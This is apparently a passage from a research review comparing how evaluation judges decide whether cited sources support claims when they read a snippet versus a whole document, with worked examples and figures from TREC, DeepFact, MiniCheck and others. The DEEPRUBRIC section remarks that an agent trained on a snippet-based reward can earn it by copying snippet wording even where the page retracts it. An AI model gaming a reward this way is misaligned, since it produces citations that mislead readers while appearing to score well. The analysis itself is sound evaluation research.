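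*Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) describes longer and more complex questions than in the previous edition, but the judge still reads only the first cited segment. GPT-OSS 120B, an open-weight model, replaced GPT-4o as the automatic judge.

Another TREC track shows that assessors can work from entire documents when the documents are short. *Overview of the TREC 2025 RAGTIME Track* (Lawrie, MacAvaney and colleagues, 2026) describes tests in which systems write reports from news stories in Arabic, Chinese, English and Russian. Assessors check each sentence against the whole cited article. The longest articles have 24,000 characters, but the median English article has 2,478, about the length of three segments.

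RAGTIME counts more of each source as evidence than the other track does, but its rule for combining sources is stricter. A sentence is supported only if *every* document it cites fully supports it alone. The cycling sentence would fail, even though assessors could read both pages in full. Because the tracks differ in this rule as well as in the length of the evidence, a gap between their support scores would not measure the effect of context.

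The organisers needed 25,032 judgements, but assessors completed only 17,071 because of an error in assigning the tasks. The organisers used GPT-5 Mini to make the remaining 7,961. On a sample of 1,000 pairs that people had already judged, the model's precision and recall were both about 0.81.

### Prompts that limit the evidence

Many newer evaluations use a general-purpose language model as the judge, and the researchers choose how much of the source to include in its prompt. The prompts often contain a claim, some source text and an instruction to ignore outside knowledge. The source text ranges from a snippet to a whole paper.

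*DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) gives its judge the user's question, a statement and a snippet from the cited document, and asks whether the snippet supports the statement. "Fully supported" requires that "most information" in the statement comes from the snippet and that the two are almost identical. This is looser than Liu and colleagues' rule, which requires support for all the information. *DEEPRUBRIC* also uses the verdict as part of the reward when training research agents. An agent can earn this part of the reward by staying close to the wording of a snippet, even if the rest of the page retracts what the snippet states.

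*CompareDR* (2026) excludes search snippets as evidence and gives the judge passages from the body of the source. The judge must preserve conditions, dates, scale and qualifications, and must not treat a failure to obtain the source as a contradiction. It gives one verdict on the citation, using only the sources the report originally cited, and another on the fact, using any evidence available. A good source that the evaluators found later therefore cannot change the verdict on a bad citation. Both verdicts still depend on which passages were selected for the judge.

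Other prompts give the judge the whole cited page. In *Understanding DeepResearch via Reports* (2025), the judge may combine several pieces of information from the page's web content to reach a conclusion. It must also identify the sentences that support the fact.

The evaluation in *Beyond Single-shot Writing* also fetches the page, but to reduce costs, the judge reads a summary written by a small model, GPT-4.1-nano. The summary covers the whole page, so it may include a correction that a snippet would miss, but it may also omit a condition that matters to the claim.

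*InsightRAG* (2026), which concerns computer-written surveys of scientific literature, shows its judge the most text, giving it the complete cited paper with page markers. The prompt requires the judge to read the whole paper before deciding, then identify the strongest supporting passage and its page. The researchers used this prompt on 74 pairs of claims and papers.

But the reported results leave out some of what the judge found in the full text. The label "partially supported" includes claims that overstate the cited paper, and the final "Supported" rate combines full and partial support. So a citation still counts as a success even if the judge reads the whole paper and finds that the claim is too broad.

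### Choosing from the whole source, scoring from three sentences

Walden, Ricci and colleagues (2025), in *How Grounded is Wikipedia?*, use both document-level and snippet-level evidence. They split sentences from 1,485 Wikipedia biographies into small claims and checked almost 100,000 claims from the articles' main text against the sources Wikipedia cites. The annotator sees the entire source, selects up to three sentences that together give the strongest evidence for or against the claim, and then scores the claim from −1 (fully refuted) to 1 (fully supported).

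In the second step, annotators must score the claim using only the selected sentences. If the claim mentions that London is in England, and the source states this elsewhere, they cannot count that detail as supported. In the first step, annotators use the rest of the document to check that names, dates and events in the sentences they select match those in the claim.

Three of the researchers annotated a trial set of 160 claims, and GPT-4o-mini then annotated the full collection with similar instructions. It scored 26.5% of claims in the main text at zero or below, which counts as unsupported by the cited sources. This rate combines snippet-level and document-level judging, because the model could search the whole source but scored each claim on at most three sentences from it. The model therefore had a better chance of finding support than a judge with one arbitrary passage, but a claim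 that needs a fourth sentence can lose some of its score even if the document fully supports it. Walden and colleagues say that three sentences were enough for the vast majority of claims. The 26.5% figure covers only sources that are freely available online.

When a claim in the main text needed more than one selected sentence, those sentences were 8.7 sentences apart on average. A ten-sentence segment like TREC's could hold two sentences that far apart only if it started in the right place, and in many other cases it would leave one of them out.

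The table below lists the methods roughly from the smallest evidence unit to the largest.

| Method | What the judge sees of the source | Judge |
|---|---|---|
| *DEEPRUBRIC* | Snippets from the cited document | Language model |
| TREC RAG 2024 (Thakur and colleagues) | First cited segment, ten sentences | NIST assessors and GPT-4o |
| TREC RAG 2025 (Upadhyay and colleagues) | First cited segment, ten sentences | NIST assessors and GPT-OSS 120B |
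| ALCE (Gao and colleagues) | Up to three cited passages of 100 words, joined | NLI model |
| CiteEval (Xu and colleagues) | All ten retrieved passages, cited or not | Human raters and GPT-4o |
| *CompareDR* | Selected passages from the body of the source | Language model |
| Wikipedia study (Walden and colleagues) | Whole source for selection, at most three sentences for scoring | GPT-4o-mini, after a human trial |
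| *Beyond Single-shot Writing* | Summary of the cited page | Language model |
| *Understanding DeepResearch via Reports* | Web content of the cited page | Language model |
| RAGTIME (Lawrie and colleagues) | Each cited news article in full | NIST assessors, with GPT-5 Mini for missing judgements |
| Search engine audit (Liu and colleagues) | All cited web pages | Crowd workers |
| *InsightRAG* | Complete text of the cited paper | Language model |

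### One answer scored twice

An invented example shows how the evidence unit affects recall. A user asks about a new tram line in Millbrook. The answer has four sentences, each citing a different web page. A strict judge scores it once from the snippets and once from the full pages.

| Sentence in the answer | Snippet | Rest of the page | Snippet verdict | Document verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
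| The Millbrook tram line opened in 2019. | "The Millbrook tram line opened in 2019." | Nothing more about the date | Supported | Supported |
| The line cost £240 million. | "The final bill came to £240 million." | The sentence before names the Millbrook line | Not supported | Supported |
| It carries 30,000 passengers a day. | "The Millbrook line carries 30,000 passengers a day." | The words come from an old advertisement, and the page gives the real figure as 18,000 | Supported | Not supported |
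| It cut car traffic in the town centre by a tenth. | "The tram cut car traffic there by a tenth." | "There" means Millbrook town centre | Not supported | Supported |

Citation recall is 2/4 (50%) when the judge uses the snippets and 3/4 (75%) when it uses the documents. Three of the four verdicts change, but recall rises by only one sentence because two citations gain support and one loses it.

The changes can also cancel out completely. Suppose the fourth page is about a different town, so both judges reject its citation. Recall is then 50% with either judge, even though they still disagree about the second and third sentences.

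TREC's half points can make disagreements between the two judgments even harder to see. In the original table, if the snippet judge gives partial support to the second and fourth sentences because the amounts match but the names are missing, the weighted recall from snippets is (1 + 0.5 + 1 + 0.5) ÷ 4. From the documents it is (1 + 1 + 0 + 1) ÷ 4. Both equal 0.75. Only comparing the two verdicts on each sentence would reveal that the snippet judge had accepted the wrong passenger figure.

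## How automatic judges read a snippet, separate chunks or a whole document

Automatic judges fall into five main designs, which differ in how much of the source the judge reads and whether it reads the parts together.

| Design | What the judge reads | What it returns | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single snippet | One passage and the claim | A probability or a label | Misses everything outside the passage |
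| Separate chunks | Every part of the document, one at a time | A score for each chunk, combined by a rule | Ignores a chunk that withdraws another |
| Retrieved passages | A few passages that a search picks from the full text | One label for the set | The search leaves out the passage that matters |
| Whole document | All the text at once | One label | Overlooks evidence deep in a long text |
| Search agent | Whatever it finds in the source or elsewhere | A label and a written reason | Checks whether the claim is true, not whether the cited source supports it |

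### A single snippet

The simplest design gives an NLI model one snippet and one claim. The model outputs the probabilities that the snippet entails the claim, contradicts it, or does neither. Software compares the entailment probability with a threshold, often 0.5, and labels the claim "supported" or "unsupported". Because the model sees only the snippet, any missing context, such as a name or a correction, can make the verdict wrong.

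Early attempts to give NLI models a whole document went badly because developers had trained them mostly on pairs of sentences. *SummaC* (Laban, Schnabel and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a short article and a three-sentence summary whose last sentence has no support in the article. A model given both texts whole put the probability of entailment at 0.91. In the paper's pilot tests, such models failed on documents of 50 sentences or more.

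### Separate chunks, with the highest score kept

*SummaC* splits the article into sentences and scores each one against each sentence of the summary. In the example, the four article sentences score 0.02, 0.98, 0.43 and 0.00 for the first summary sentence, and the method keeps the highest, 0.98. The highest scores for the other two summary sentences are 0.99 and 0.04, so the unsupported sentence now stands out. The score for the whole summary is the average of the three, 0.67.

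A citation check usually concerns one claim, so it needs no average. Let the document D consist of chunks d₁ to dₙ, and let m(dᵢ, c) be the model's entailment score for claim c when it reads only chunk dᵢ. The document's score is then

S(D, c) = max { m(d₁, c), m(d₂, c), …, m(dₙ, c) }

and the judge accepts the claim if S(D, c) is above the threshold. *MiniCheck* (2024), a small model for checking generated text, applies the same rule across several documents: it accepts a sentence if at least one document supports it.

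Here are invented scores for the paper on the relapse drug and the claim that the drug halves relapses.

| Chunk | Content | Entailment | Contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Background on the disease | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| 2 | Patients on the drug had half as many relapses as patients on a placebo | 0.96 | 0.01 |
| 3 | Design of the new, larger trial | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| 4 | The new trial found no difference between the groups | 0.01 | 0.95 |
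| 5 | The authors conclude that the earlier result does not hold | 0.01 | 0.90 |

The highest entailment score is 0.96, so the judge accepts the claim. The rule is attractive because the judge would also accept the claim if the supporting chunk were number 190 of 200. But the formula leaves out contradiction scores, so chunks 4 and 5, which have high ones, don't affect the result.

This holds for any document. If d′ is a further chunk, the new score is the larger of S(D, c) and m(d′, c), so it can't be lower than S(D, c). The rule is therefore monotonic, unlike ordinary reading, in which further text can weaken the support for a claim. The rule can find support that the document provides but the snippet doesn't. However, if the snippet is one of the chunks and wrongly seems to support a claim, scoring the rest of the document can't correct the error.

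Longer documents are also more likely to be wrongly judged as supporting a claim, because a single mistaken high score is enough. Suppose the model gives a high score to one irrelevant chunk in a hundred, and that these mistakes are independent. A document with 50 irrelevant chunks then has a 39% chance (1 − 0.99⁵⁰) of containing at least one such mistake. The rule also misses support when the evidence is spread across chunks. If one chunk has George Harrison's date of birth and another has the release date of his album, neither alone supports the claim about his age, so both scores stay low.

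A real interview in *MiniCheck* shows that a speaker can partly withdraw a statement in the next sentence. One speaker reports that some airlines consider weather and labour problems to be beyond their control. Another, Trippler, replies, "I believe those are in their control," and then adds, "Weather, I understand." A generated summary says that experts disagree with the airlines about both. A chunk that ended after Trippler's first sentence would seem to support the summary, but it would leave out the concession about weather.

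Laban and colleagues noticed that their method depended too heavily on extreme scores, so they built a second version that uses all the scores. It sorts the scores for each summary sentence into 50 bins, and a small trained component turns the distribution into one number. On six collections of news summaries, this raised balanced accuracy from 72.1% to 74.4%. Balanced accuracy is the average of accuracy on supported items and accuracy on unsupported ones, so random guessing scores about 50%.

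The second version still used only entailment scores. When Laban and colleagues added contradiction scores, balanced accuracy changed by between −0.4 and +1.0 points, depending on the NLI model. *MiniCheck* drops contradiction as a separate class because it is rare in the datasets it uses. That is reasonable for those datasets, but we can't use them to measure how often the highest-score rule would miss a retraction in a web page or a paper. Rejecting a claim whenever any chunk contradicts it would not work either. The relapse paper supports the claim that its new trial found no difference, but a judge that read only chunk 2 might well decide that the chunk contradicts the claim.

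The best chunk size depends on the model. Laban and colleagues compared four sizes under the plain highest-score rule, using two NLI models trained on different data.

| Article text scored at a time | Model trained on MNLI | Model trained on MNLI and VitaminC |
|---|---|---|
| Whole article | 57.4% | 73.1% |
| Paragraph | 65.2% | 72.6% |
| Two sentences | 71.2% | 72.5% |
| One sentence | 70.3% | 72.1% |

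Splitting the article made a large difference for the first model. The second model, which handled long input better, did slightly better with the whole article than with single sentences. Laban and colleagues still recommended sentence pairs because their trained version worked best with short units. But the second column suggests that much of the early case for chunks came from the weakness of the models.

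*MiniCheck* tried to train a judge to handle spread-out evidence. GPT-4 wrote pairs of sentences that supported a fact only in combination, then wrote documents that contained both sentences or only one. A model trained partly on these examples reached an average balanced accuracy of 74.7% on ten datasets, against 75.3% for GPT-4, and cost less than 1/400 as much to run. None of the ten datasets requires the judge to combine evidence from distant parts of a document, so the result is little evidence of how well the model would judge long reports.

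### Passages retrieved from the full text

A third kind of judge searches the source for passages related to the claim, then reads the best matches together. This lets it combine a date in one passage with a date in another. *SemanticCite* (Haan, 2025) describes such a system for academic papers.

The software cuts the cited paper into chunks of 512 characters that overlap by 50. One search picks the 15 chunks closest to the claim in meaning, and another picks 15 that share its words. A ranking model then selects the best three, and a language model labels the claim supported, partially supported, unsupported or uncertain, and gives reasons and a confidence score.

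Haan calls this full-text verification. The search covers the whole paper, but the judge reads at most about 1,500 characters of it, roughly a long paragraph. The ranking favours chunks that resemble the claim. In the relapse paper, it would almost certainly select the sentence that mentions half as many relapses, but it might miss one that says only "the earlier result does not hold".

The system also rewrites the claim before it searches. In Haan's example, the claim that a 2020 study found a 30% lower cardiovascular risk from exercise becomes a general claim that exercise lowers the risk by 30%. This makes the search easier but can change which verdict is correct, as it would for a claim about the early trial in the relapse paper.

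Haan trained small models for the labelling step, and the best agreed with the reference labels on 66% of 112 test cases. GPT-4.1 had produced those labels, also from retrieved snippets, so the figure measures how well a small model imitates a larger one given the same kind of evidence.

### The whole document in one input

A long-context model can read a whole document, so in principle it can detect when a later passage withdraws an earlier one. In practice, this depends mainly on whether the document fits in the model's context window and whether the model uses all of it. *Fast and Faithful* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2026) puts typical contracts at 15,000 to 30,000 tokens and clinical trial reports at 20,000 to 50,000, while many small checking models accept only about 8,000.

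One study tested checkers on documents too long for them to read in full. A language model wrote responses based on stories, articles and government reports averaging 17,500 tokens, and the researchers had unsupported passages inserted into half of the responses. A checker that could read 32,000 tokens found 55% of the unsupported text, while one limited to 8,000 tokens, which could not read part of the document in 95% of cases, found 6%.

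The 6% is surprising because a strict judge missing half of the evidence should reject too much, catching most invented passages along with many good ones. It suggests that the truncated checker mostly accepted text when it lacked the evidence to judge it, much as the models that Wadden and colleagues trained on evidence sentences still gave verdicts when they had too little evidence. The comparison also uses a document cut off at a fixed length, so it doesn't show that reading everything beats a good search for relevant passages.

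Even with the larger window, the long-context checker still missed 45% of the unsupported text. In a separate test, *Fast and Faithful* measured whether the underlying model could use a detail from earlier in the text. The model did this reliably when the detail was up to about 2,000 tokens back, but struggled beyond about 4,000. So a model can accept a long document and still be unable to connect a statement on one page with a correction many pages later.

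General-purpose language models also tend to judge less accurately as the input grows. In *Context Shapes LLMs Retrieval-Augmented Fact-Checking Effectiveness*, Bernardelle, Civelli and colleagues (2026) gave five open models a claim and the evidence needed to judge it, surrounded by filler from the Wikipedia article on llamas. They varied the total length from about 2,000 to 16,000 tokens and placed the evidence at 11 different depths. Accuracy generally fell with length and was lowest when the evidence was away from the beginning and end.

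The position of the evidence could matter more than the length of the text. On one dataset, Llama 3.1 70B's accuracy never fell below 83% when the evidence came at the very start. When the evidence came 70% of the way through, its accuracy was 83% at 2,000 tokens but 64% at 8,000. Qwen3-32B was much steadier, and both Qwen3 models did worse at 4,000 tokens than at 8,000, so accuracy does not fall by a fixed amount with each added page.

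Text about llamas is a poor substitute for the rest of a real document, which could help the judge by supplying a missing name or mislead it with similar names and numbers. The models could also judge many of the claims correctly from what they learned in training. On a set of climate claims, Llama 3.1 70B was right 83% of the time without evidence and 84% with it. High accuracy on such claims doesn't show that the judge used the source, and a judge that relies on its training may accept a true claim that the cited page never mentions.

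*LongNovel* (2026) tests whether models can find errors in summaries of novels, with sources of up to 100,000 tokens. Here too, accuracy tended to fall as the source grew, for both commercial and open models. At 64,000 tokens and above, some models repeated themselves or wrote a new summary instead of doing the task. Asking for step-by-step reasoning raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's accuracy at 32,000 tokens from 66.5% to 71.5%, but lowered DeepSeek-V3's.

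*How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) covers more models but tests question answering rather than judging claims. It compared 26 models at 32,000 and 128,000 tokens and found that almost all were less accurate at the longer length, by more than 25 points for three Llama models and by much less for others. With longer input, models also more often invented answers about things the documents never mentioned. A judge with the same tendency would mark claims as supported when the documents don't support them.

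These length tests measure how much a judge's performance drops with extra text when the necessary evidence is present either way. They don't measure the errors caused by a snippet that leaves out the evidence, so they don't settle whether a judge should read a snippet or a document. Many of the models are also old or small by late-2026 standards, so the strongest current models may not show drops of the same size.

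### An agent that searches within and beyond the source

DeepFact-Eval, the verifier in *DeepFact*, chooses what to read. It first interprets the claim in the context of the report, then generates up to five search queries and retrieves documents through Google. A smaller model summarises each document, and the agent asks follow-up questions about details the summary may have left out. If the evidence is still insufficient, it can search once more. It returns a verdict of supported, inconclusive or contradictory, with a written rationale.

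DeepFact-Eval checks a claim against the published literature, not just the cited source. It can therefore accept a true claim that the cited source doesn't address, and reject a claim that faithfully repeats an outdated paper. To judge a citation with it, someone would have to restrict the agent to the cited document.

*DeepFact* compares its verifier with other systems on 621 sentences from research reports, counting both inconclusive and contradictory verdicts as unsupported. All the systems in this table used GPT-4.1. Precision is the share of accepted sentences that were supported, and recall is the share of supported sentences that the system accepted.

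| System | Type | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFact-Eval | Search agent that reads documents | 83.4% | 85.7% | 88.2% |
| GPT-Researcher | General research agent | 69.1% | 66.7% | 98.9% |
| FIRE | Traditional fact-checking pipeline | 58.5% | 69.2% | 58.3% |
| SAFE | Traditional pipeline, judges search snippets | 55.9% | 76.3% | 40.6% |
| VeriScore | Traditional pipeline, judges search snippets | 52.5% | 71.9% | 37.0% |

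GPT-Researcher was the best of the other research agents, and FIRE was the best traditional pipeline. About 59% of the test sentences are supported, so a system that always answered "supported" would have done about as well as FIRE.

The snippet-based checkers mostly erred by rejecting supported sentences. SAFE's figures imply that it rejected over 200 supported sentences and accepted only about 50 unsupported ones. *DeepFact* explains that claims in research reports rarely match a single passage word for word, because the evidence is often spread across a document. GPT-Researcher, by contrast, accepted almost every supported sentence, but also many unsupported ones for which it had found only loosely related text.

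DeepFact-Eval and FIRE differ in several ways besides document context, so the 25-point gap between them cannot be credited to context alone.

The checkers searched separately, so they didn't judge the same sources. A checker that never found the right paper would have failed even if it had read every document in full. Their budgets also differed greatly. DeepFact-Eval processed about 517,000 input tokens per claim at a cost of $1.16, while the snippet-based pipelines cost next to nothing. Budget alone can't explain the result, though, since GPT-Researcher was slightly less accurate with a larger budget, at 68.3%. A cheaper version of DeepFact-Eval that checked ten related claims together cost $0.21 per claim and still reached 76.3%.

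The way the systems combine verdicts also affects the results. The traditional pipelines split each sentence into atomic claims, and the researchers counted the sentence as unsupported if any claim failed. DeepFact-Eval gave one verdict for the whole sentence. If a sentence has four supported claims and a checker recognises each with a probability of 85%, independently of the others, the sentence will pass only 52% of the time. Some of the missed support in the table may therefore come from requiring every claim to pass, not from the short snippets.

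The reference labels may also favour DeepFact-Eval. Experts first labelled the sentences on their own, then revised their labels over three rounds after reading verdicts and reasons from AI agents. In the last two rounds, these came from two versions of DeepFact-Eval. The revisions clearly improved the labels overall, as the experts' accuracy on test items with known answers rose from 60.8% to 90.9%. But on sentences without a known answer, experts who had read DeepFact-Eval's reasoning may have adopted its mistakes.

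### Separating search errors from judgement errors

A wrong verdict can mean that the system never found the evidence or that the judge misread it. In *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (November 2026), Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues saved what the judge read for each claim so that they could tell the two apart. They used 293 claims from FEVER and FEVER 2.0, which are based on Wikipedia, and AVeriTeC, which contains real claims that fact-checkers had investigated. The judge was Qwen 3.5 with 9 billion parameters.

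The study has two conditions. In the "selected" condition, the system searches a tiny collection built from the datasets' own annotated evidence. All FEVER claims share 46 passages and all FEVER 2.0 claims share 52, while each AVeriTeC claim has its own set of one to ten questions and answers written by annotators. In the "full" condition, it searches FEVER's complete Wikipedia snapshot (about 20.8 million two-sentence passages) for FEVER and FEVER 2.0 claims, and the archived web pages collected for each claim in AVeriTeC.

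"Full" describes what the system can search. In both conditions, the judge reads at most eight passages and 16,000 characters, so the comparison is between an easy search and a hard one and doesn't test snippets against whole documents.

With a single search per claim, accuracy fell by 17 to 29 points in the full condition. The last two columns show the number of correct verdicts in the selected and full conditions, respectively.

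| Dataset | Accuracy, selected | Accuracy, full | Correct on "not enough information" claims | Correct on all other claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER | 81.0% | 62.0% | 24, then 6 (of 34) | 57, then 56 (of 66) |
| FEVER 2.0 | 74.2% | 57.0% | 25, then 8 (of 31) | 44, then 45 (of 62) |
| AVeriTeC | 65.0% | 36.0% | 6, then 1 (of 7) | 59, then 35 (of 93) |

On the Wikipedia claims, the system did about as well as before when evidence existed. Almost all of the loss came from claims that the datasets label "not enough information". In the selected condition, the collection had nothing about the subjects of 39 of these 65 claims, so the lack of evidence was easy to detect. The complete Wikipedia has pages about those subjects, and with it the judge tended to label the claims supported or refuted. Pavlíček and colleagues did not check whether those verdicts were justified, so in some cases the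 dataset's label may be wrong.

The AVeriTeC loss has more than one possible cause. The evidence changed from an annotator's concise answer to passages of a web page, and it was also harder to find. Of the 99 claims whose annotations cite a web page, only 39 had every cited page in the collection, and the judge received text from every cited page for only six. But correct verdicts fell from 26 to 13 even among those 39 claims, so pages missing from the collection can't explain the whole loss.

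The selected condition is more informative about the judge because the search almost always succeeded. The system made 62 errors on claims with annotated evidence, and in 56 of them the judge had all of that evidence. In one case, the claim was that Labor Day is incapable of honouring workers' contributions to the country's prosperity. The judge found the sentence that refutes this and reasoned correctly, but gave the verdict "supported". An automatic rule detected the mismatch and changed the verdict to "not enough information", which was also wrong.

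Such rules caused many of the system's failures to give a definite verdict. In 33 cases, the system answered "not enough information" although the judge had complete evidence for a definite verdict. The judge itself gave no definite verdict in 15 of these cases, and rules overrode its verdict in the other 18. In some of the 15, the judge applied a strict standard of proof. For example, given evidence that *Conquest of the Planet of the Apes* is a science-fiction film, it did not rule out the claim that the film is a horror film. A longer passage might not have changed that result.

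More searching didn't recover the lost accuracy. An agent that chose its own searches in the full condition used eight to eleven model calls per claim, compared with about one for the single search. It scored 4 points higher than the single search on FEVER, 5.4 lower on FEVER 2.0, 6 higher on AVeriTeC and 1.5 lower on 714 further Wikipedia claims, all within the margin of error. DeepFact-Eval's strong result contrasts with this, but the claims here are mostly simpler than those in research reports and the model is much smaller.

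Pavlíček and colleagues also ran the same condition twice to check whether the judge's verdicts would match, with the model set to give its most likely output every time. In the selected condition, the judge received an identical request for all 293 claims but gave a different verdict on 20. For 11 of them (3.8% of the total), the change turned a right answer into a wrong one or the reverse. Overall accuracy changed little because these changes nearly cancelled out.

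In the full condition, two search methods sent the judge identical requests for 245 claims, and the correctness of the verdict differed for 5. When one loaded copy of the model handled every call, it differed for 1 of 248. Stored results from earlier requests may be responsible, but the study did not isolate the cause. Anyone comparing snippet and document verdicts therefore also needs to run the judge twice on the same text, because a few percent of verdicts may change even when the evidence doesn't.

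## How often the verdict changes

Measuring how often a verdict changes requires giving one judge the same claims and citations twice, once with the snippet and once with the document. Few studies do anything like this, and the closest to a direct measurement resulted from a programming mistake. Several others report percentages that look like rates of verdict change but count something else, such as how often a judge needed more text.

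### A cut at 1,500 characters

Cochran (2026), in *Single-Round Vector RAG vs an LLM-Compiled Wiki*, compared two systems for answering questions about 24 research papers. One searched the papers for relevant passages, and the other browsed a wiki that a model had written from them. Claude Opus 4.7 answered 13 questions with each system and split the answers into atomic claims. GPT-5.4 then judged each cited claim against the cited text as supported, partial, contradicted or unsupported.

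The scoring script kept only the first 1,500 characters of each cited passage. The search system's passages were about 2,500 characters long, so the cut affected 128 of its 132 cited claims. The wiki excerpts averaged about 430 characters, and none were cut. After a check by human annotators exposed the mistake, Cochran had the same model judge the same claims again with the full passages. Cochran also repeated the judging with the shortened passages to see how many verdicts would change anyway.

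| Run on the search system's 132 cited claims | Verdicts that differ from the first run | Supported | Unsupported |
|---|---|---|---|
| First run, passages cut | – | 18.9% | 34.1% |
| Repeat, passages still cut | 19 (14%) | 22.7% | 36.4% |
| Full passages | 57 (43%) | 53.8% | 12.1% |

Restoring the missing text changed 57 verdicts, three times as many as repeating the run did. Nearly all the changes were towards support. The number of supported claims rose from 25 to 71, so at most 5 claims can have lost that label.

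Cutting the passages short had also put the two systems in the wrong order. In the first run, 40.2% of the wiki's claims were supported, compared with 18.9% of the search system's. With full passages, the search system led with 53.8%, and the wiki had 41.5%.

The judge agreed with human readers more often when it saw the full passages. Two annotators read the full passages for 100 claims, 50 from each system, and agreed with each other on whether 94 of them were supported. The judge's agreement with one annotator rose from 54 claims in the first run to 69 with full passages, and with the other from 50 to 65. For 14 claims from the search system, both annotators found support where the judge had found none in the first run. In 13 of those, some of the claim's key terms appeared only after the point where the first run's text was cut off. In most of the remaining disagreements, the annotators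 called the claim supported and the judge called it partial.

The 43% rate compares snippets with longer passages, not whole documents. A judge given the entire paper might have changed more verdicts, in either direction. The rate also varied between systems. Cochran tested a version of the search system that splits each question into smaller ones and searches for each separately. For that version, restoring the text changed only 46 of 219 verdicts (21%), although the cut had affected 200 of the claims.

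The direction of the changes probably depends on what the writing model had read. In this study it wrote from the retrieved passages, so cutting them removed evidence it had used. An agent that writes from search snippets, like one of the two that Singha Roy and colleagues traced, tends to produce claims that match its snippets. Reading the rest of the page is then less likely to strengthen the support for those claims and more likely to weaken it.

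### Snippets that judges could not settle

A much older figure comes from GALE, a programme run by the US defence research agency DARPA. *Evaluation of Document Citations in Phase 2 GALE Distillation* (Babko-Malaya, Hunter and colleagues, 2010) describes tests of systems that answered set types of question with short English snippets drawn from text and audio in English, Chinese and Arabic. Annotators marked about 30% of snippets "Missing Context", meaning that they had to open the source document to decide whether the snippet was relevant to the question.

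One question was where Robert Zoellick, then US deputy secretary of state, had been in November 2005. A system returned "Robert Zoellick was in China". The snippet has no date, so the annotators had to look one up in the document.

The 30% figure measures how often annotators needed the document, but not what they decided after reading it. If the document put the visit in November, the snippet was relevant, and a lenient judge would have reached the same verdict from the snippet alone. The annotators were also judging whether a snippet answered a question, not whether a document supported a claim.

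In GALE, opening the document also served as a check on the translation, because many snippets were machine-translated. Babko-Malaya and colleagues give the example of a source saying that 300 people visited a town, which a system might translate as people visiting 300 towns. An annotator who read only the English snippet would have no reason to suspect a mistake, so a count of visibly incomplete snippets would miss it.

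In *Assessing the Role of Discourse References in Entailment Inference*, Mirkin, Dagan and Padó (2010) studied 120 pairs, each made up of a sentence from a news story and a hypothesis that the sentence entails when read in context. In one pair, the sentence is "Their relationship was supposedly responsible for why he killed Kennedy," and the hypothesis is that Oswald killed President Kennedy. A reader needs the earlier text to learn that "he" is Oswald.

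In 44% of the pairs, the inference depended on resolving a reference of this kind. In another 28%, resolving it helped, but background knowledge could have replaced it. Document-only support is therefore probably common when the snippet is one sentence and the judge is strict, but the 44% is only a rough guide. Some of the references were within the sentence itself, so a judge with the sentence alone could have resolved them. For more than a quarter of the expressions that needed explaining, Mirkin and colleagues had to go to a different document, so even the whole source would not have been enough. Because they analysed only cases of entailment, their sample could not contain snippet-only support.

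The system by Sadeghi and colleagues had to go beyond the abstract for 33% of claims, a modern counterpart to the GALE figure. That share depends on the model as well as the abstract. In a test on 565 claims, GPT-5.4 answered "not enough information" for 33% of the claims that the abstract did support. Claude Sonnet 4.6 more often made the opposite mistake, accepting 34% of the claims for which the abstract had too little information. A system that used GPT-5.4 for the first reading would therefore open many papers unnecessarily, while one that used Claude Sonnet 4.6 would fail to open many papers it needed.

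That study's dataset can't be used to measure how often reading the full paper changes the verdict. Its labels record only whether the abstract supports the claim, so a correct reversal based on the full text is scored as an error.

### Judge errors blamed on missing text

In *AttributionBench*, Li, Yue and colleagues (2024) investigated why an automatic judge made mistakes. They combined seven datasets in which people had labelled whether evidence supported a claim, then tested automatic judges against those labels. The people had often seen the whole web page, but the automatic judge received only an extract that an annotator had copied from it.

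They examined 321 errors by GPT-3.5. About two-thirds (66.0%) came from missing or misreading details in text that the model did have. They attributed 26.8% to the difference in what the model and the annotators could see, and divided these into two groups:

- In 15.6% of the errors, the extract lacked necessary information or contained an ambiguous reference. One claim was that Kellie Pickler won season 16 of *Dancing with the Stars*. The extract had the page title, which named the season, and a sentence that said "Pickler" and her partner won. GPT-3.5 accepted the claim, but the human label was "not attributable" because the surname alone was ambiguous.
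- In 11.2%, the human label did not seem to follow from the extract. One claim was that Ireland last qualified for the World Cup in 2002. The extract said that by 2026, Ireland would not have played in "the finals" since a campaign 24 years earlier. The human label was "attributable", and GPT-3.5 disagreed. Li and colleagues consider it impossible to reach the human verdict from the extract, though the original page may support it.

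Neither example is clear-cut. The rest of the page would surely have identified Pickler as Kellie, so an annotator who used it should have been more willing to accept the claim, not less. In the Ireland example, subtracting 24 from 2026 gives 2002, and the "According to" test allowed the same kind of subtraction for George Harrison's age. The extract therefore lacks little except the name of the competition.

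Even if every error was classified correctly, 26.8% is a share of one judge's errors, not of all its verdicts. Suppose a judge is wrong about 250 of 1,000 claims. If missing text explains 26.8% of those errors, it explains 67 of them, or 6.7% of all verdicts. This conversion can't be done for the real study, because Li and colleagues took up to 50 errors from each dataset, whatever its size or error rate.

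An error analysis also leaves out every claim on which the model and the annotators agreed. Some of those verdicts might have changed if the model had read the whole page. The study compares a model with people, and the two differ in more than the amount of text they read. Li and colleagues warn against concluding that nearly a quarter of the human labels are wrong.

### Checking the snippet against its own document

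The lowest figures come from *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, which tested snippets that two open-source research agents, Nvidia's AI-Q and ModelScope's MS-Agent, had extracted from web pages. GPT-5 mini read each snippet with its source document and decided whether the document supported the entire snippet. If it did not, the snippet counted as missing context. This happened with 3.8% of AI-Q's 189 snippets and 6.4% of MS-Agent's 110, or about seven snippets each.

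A word-for-word extract passes this test easily, because the judge is told to call a statement fully supported if most of its information is "supported by or extracted from the documents". In the relapse example, the sentence about half as many relapses would probably pass, because the paper contains it and the early trial did find that result.

The test also doesn't include a claim, and whether a snippet misleads a judge depends on what the answer claims. The rate at which snippets fail this test therefore can't predict how often a citation verdict based on the snippet would be wrong.

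The study's human validation doesn't cover these figures either. Two annotators gave each of 50 sentences from AI-Q one of six labels, such as "hallucination" and "insufficient citations", and a third settled disagreements. The automatic method's label matched theirs for 76% of the sentences. No label covered extracted snippets that had lost their context.

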